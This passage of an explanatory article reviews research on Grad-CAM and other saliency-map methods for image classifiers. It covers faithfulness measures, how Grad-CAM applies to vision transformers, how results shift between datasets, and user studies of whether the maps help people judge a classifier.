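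This correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy for any of the three architectures. Göller and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny give more faithful explanations as they improve, but their evidence comes from CRAFT, which explains predictions through learned concepts instead of single pixels. CRAFT's scores on a deletion test and on ROAR rose with accuracy for those two networks and stayed low for VGG-16.

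During training, the Grad-CAM maps for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 became more concentrated and more sensitive to small changes in the image. ConvNeXt-Tiny's maps were the most stable. Measured faithfulness in this study did not rise as the maps became more concentrated, so a tighter heatmap may not be a sign that a network is learning to focus on the right thing.

These comparisons cover Grad-CAM and related methods but not the vanilla gradient, so they don't show whether Grad-CAM beats it.

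### Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer

A vision transformer represents an image as tokens, which are lists of numbers, instead of convolutional feature maps. It cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into one token (768 numbers in ViT-B/16). It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. A series of blocks then updates all the tokens. In each block, a step called self-attention lets every token take in a weighted mixture of the others. At the end, a standard vision transformer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

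To use Grad-CAM, a program arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid that matches the positions of their patches in the image. The first number of every token forms one 14-by-14 feature map, the second number forms another, and so on, for 768 maps in all. The rest of the procedure is the same as for a CNN.

The choice of layer matters more in a vision transformer than in a CNN. The class scores are computed from the class token alone, so the patch tokens have no effect on them after the last block. Every gradient with respect to those patch tokens is zero, and the map is blank. Grad-CAM has to use the patch tokens from before the last block's self-attention, where they can still affect the class token. Khadka and colleagues take them from the start of the last block.

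Jia and colleagues show a blank Grad-CAM map for a vision transformer and describe this as expected for a network that isn't a CNN. But choosing too late a layer would also produce a blank map, so the result doesn't prove that Grad-CAM can't work on transformers. Swin-Tiny doesn't have this problem because it averages the cells of its final grid to get the class scores, much like a ResNet.

Even with a suitable layer, averaging the gradients causes trouble. Suppose the class token takes a share $a_n$ of its mixture from patch $n$. If we hold these shares fixed and consider a single attention step, the gradient of the class score with respect to that patch's token $p_n$ is

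$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial p_n} = a_n u$$

where $u$ is the same list of numbers for every patch. The patch's contribution is then $a_n$ times the match between $u$ and $p_n$. Two patches with the same match of 2 but shares of 0.6 and 0.01 contribute 1.2 and 0.02. Grad-CAM replaces both shares with the average over all patches, so the two patches look equally important.

This may help explain why Grad-CAM scored only 0.172 on vision transformers in Khadka and colleagues' comparison. Multiplying the photographs by its maps lowered the transformers' confidence by 79% on average, compared with 15% for the CNNs that end in global average pooling. Score-CAM also gives each feature map a single weight, but it sets that weight without gradients, and it scored 0.810. So averaging can't be the only problem, and the gradients themselves may be a poor guide to what matters in these transformers.

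### Results that change with the dataset

For an ordinary vision transformer, Jia and colleagues used attention rollout instead of Grad-CAM. Rollout averages the attention shares in each block, mixes them equally with each token's own value to account for skip connections, and multiplies the results across all the blocks. The output estimates how much each patch fed into the class token, and it is the same for every class. On the wafers, rollout had a deletion area of 0.211 when the removed parts were filled with zeros, less than half that of any Grad-CAM combination. But on the images where they also tried blurring, its area rose from 0.221 with zeros to 0.693 with blur, worse than Grad-CAM on either CNN.

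The rankings changed again on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of carpets, transistors and other products. Here the networks only had to decide whether an item was defective. The table gives deletion areas for 200 defective items:

| Network | Own method | Area with own method | Area with RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 |
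| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Vision transformer | Rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 |

RISE had easily beaten Grad-CAM on the wafers, but it lost to Grad-CAM on all three of these networks. Finer masks didn't fix the problem. The deletion test may partly explain this, because an item with blank patches still looks defective, so the probability of "defective" can stay high after the test removes the real defect.

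Rollout had the worst deletion area of the networks' own methods but the best overlap with the defect outlines, at 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues ran this part of the study with only one trained copy of each network and describe it as exploratory. They conclude that a faithfulness score describes a combination of network, method and fill, not the method alone.

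### What maps help people do

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared user studies with mathematical measures. They recruited 166 graduates in information or communication technology for an online experiment and showed each person maps from one of three methods (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). Participants studied the maps and estimated, among other tasks, how accurate an image classifier was. They also rated their trust in it and their satisfaction with the explanations. Kares and colleagues also scored the three methods on measures of faithfulness, stability, simplicity and localisation.

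Each kind of evaluation gave a different result. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. Grad-CAM improved participants' ability to judge the classifier the most, while guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores. Some of those scores correlated with how well participants understood the classifier, but better scores often went with worse understanding.

Guided backpropagation may have done well on the mathematical measures because its maps outline the main object whatever the class. Such an outline can be enough to rank the pixels well, but it doesn't help someone judge whether the classifier is reliable.

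The experiment had no group that saw the images without a map, so it shows that Grad-CAM helped more than the alternatives but not how much it helped compared with no map. It also had slightly fewer participants than the 174 Kares and colleagues had planned for, and could have missed small differences in trust. They had predicted that guided backpropagation would work best for users, so they did not set out to find a result in favour of Grad-CAM.

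According to Kares and colleagues' summary, earlier experiments had mixed results. Colin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM helped people predict the answers of one of the three classifiers they tested. Like Kares and colleagues, they found that faithfulness scores didn't indicate which maps would be useful to people. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw Grad-CAM maps predicted better than chance. Morrison and colleagues found Grad-CAM more helpful than LIME in a game, while Khadivpour and colleagues found the two about equal, though with only 20 participants and five predictions per condition.

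In every task where Grad-CAM helped, people had to estimate the classifier's accuracy or predict its answers. A blurry patch may suit these tasks because people can quickly see whether it lies on the object. But judging the classifier this way works only if it tends to be right when its heatmap is on the object, and would mislead people about a classifier that reliably recognises polar bears from the snow.

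Nguyen and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, found that localisation scores don't indicate how well a map helps people judge whether a particular answer is correct, so these scores can't replace user studies. Explanations also don't reliably make people trust a classifier more. In a review by Rong and colleagues, only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with randomly generated ones, found a positive effect on trust.
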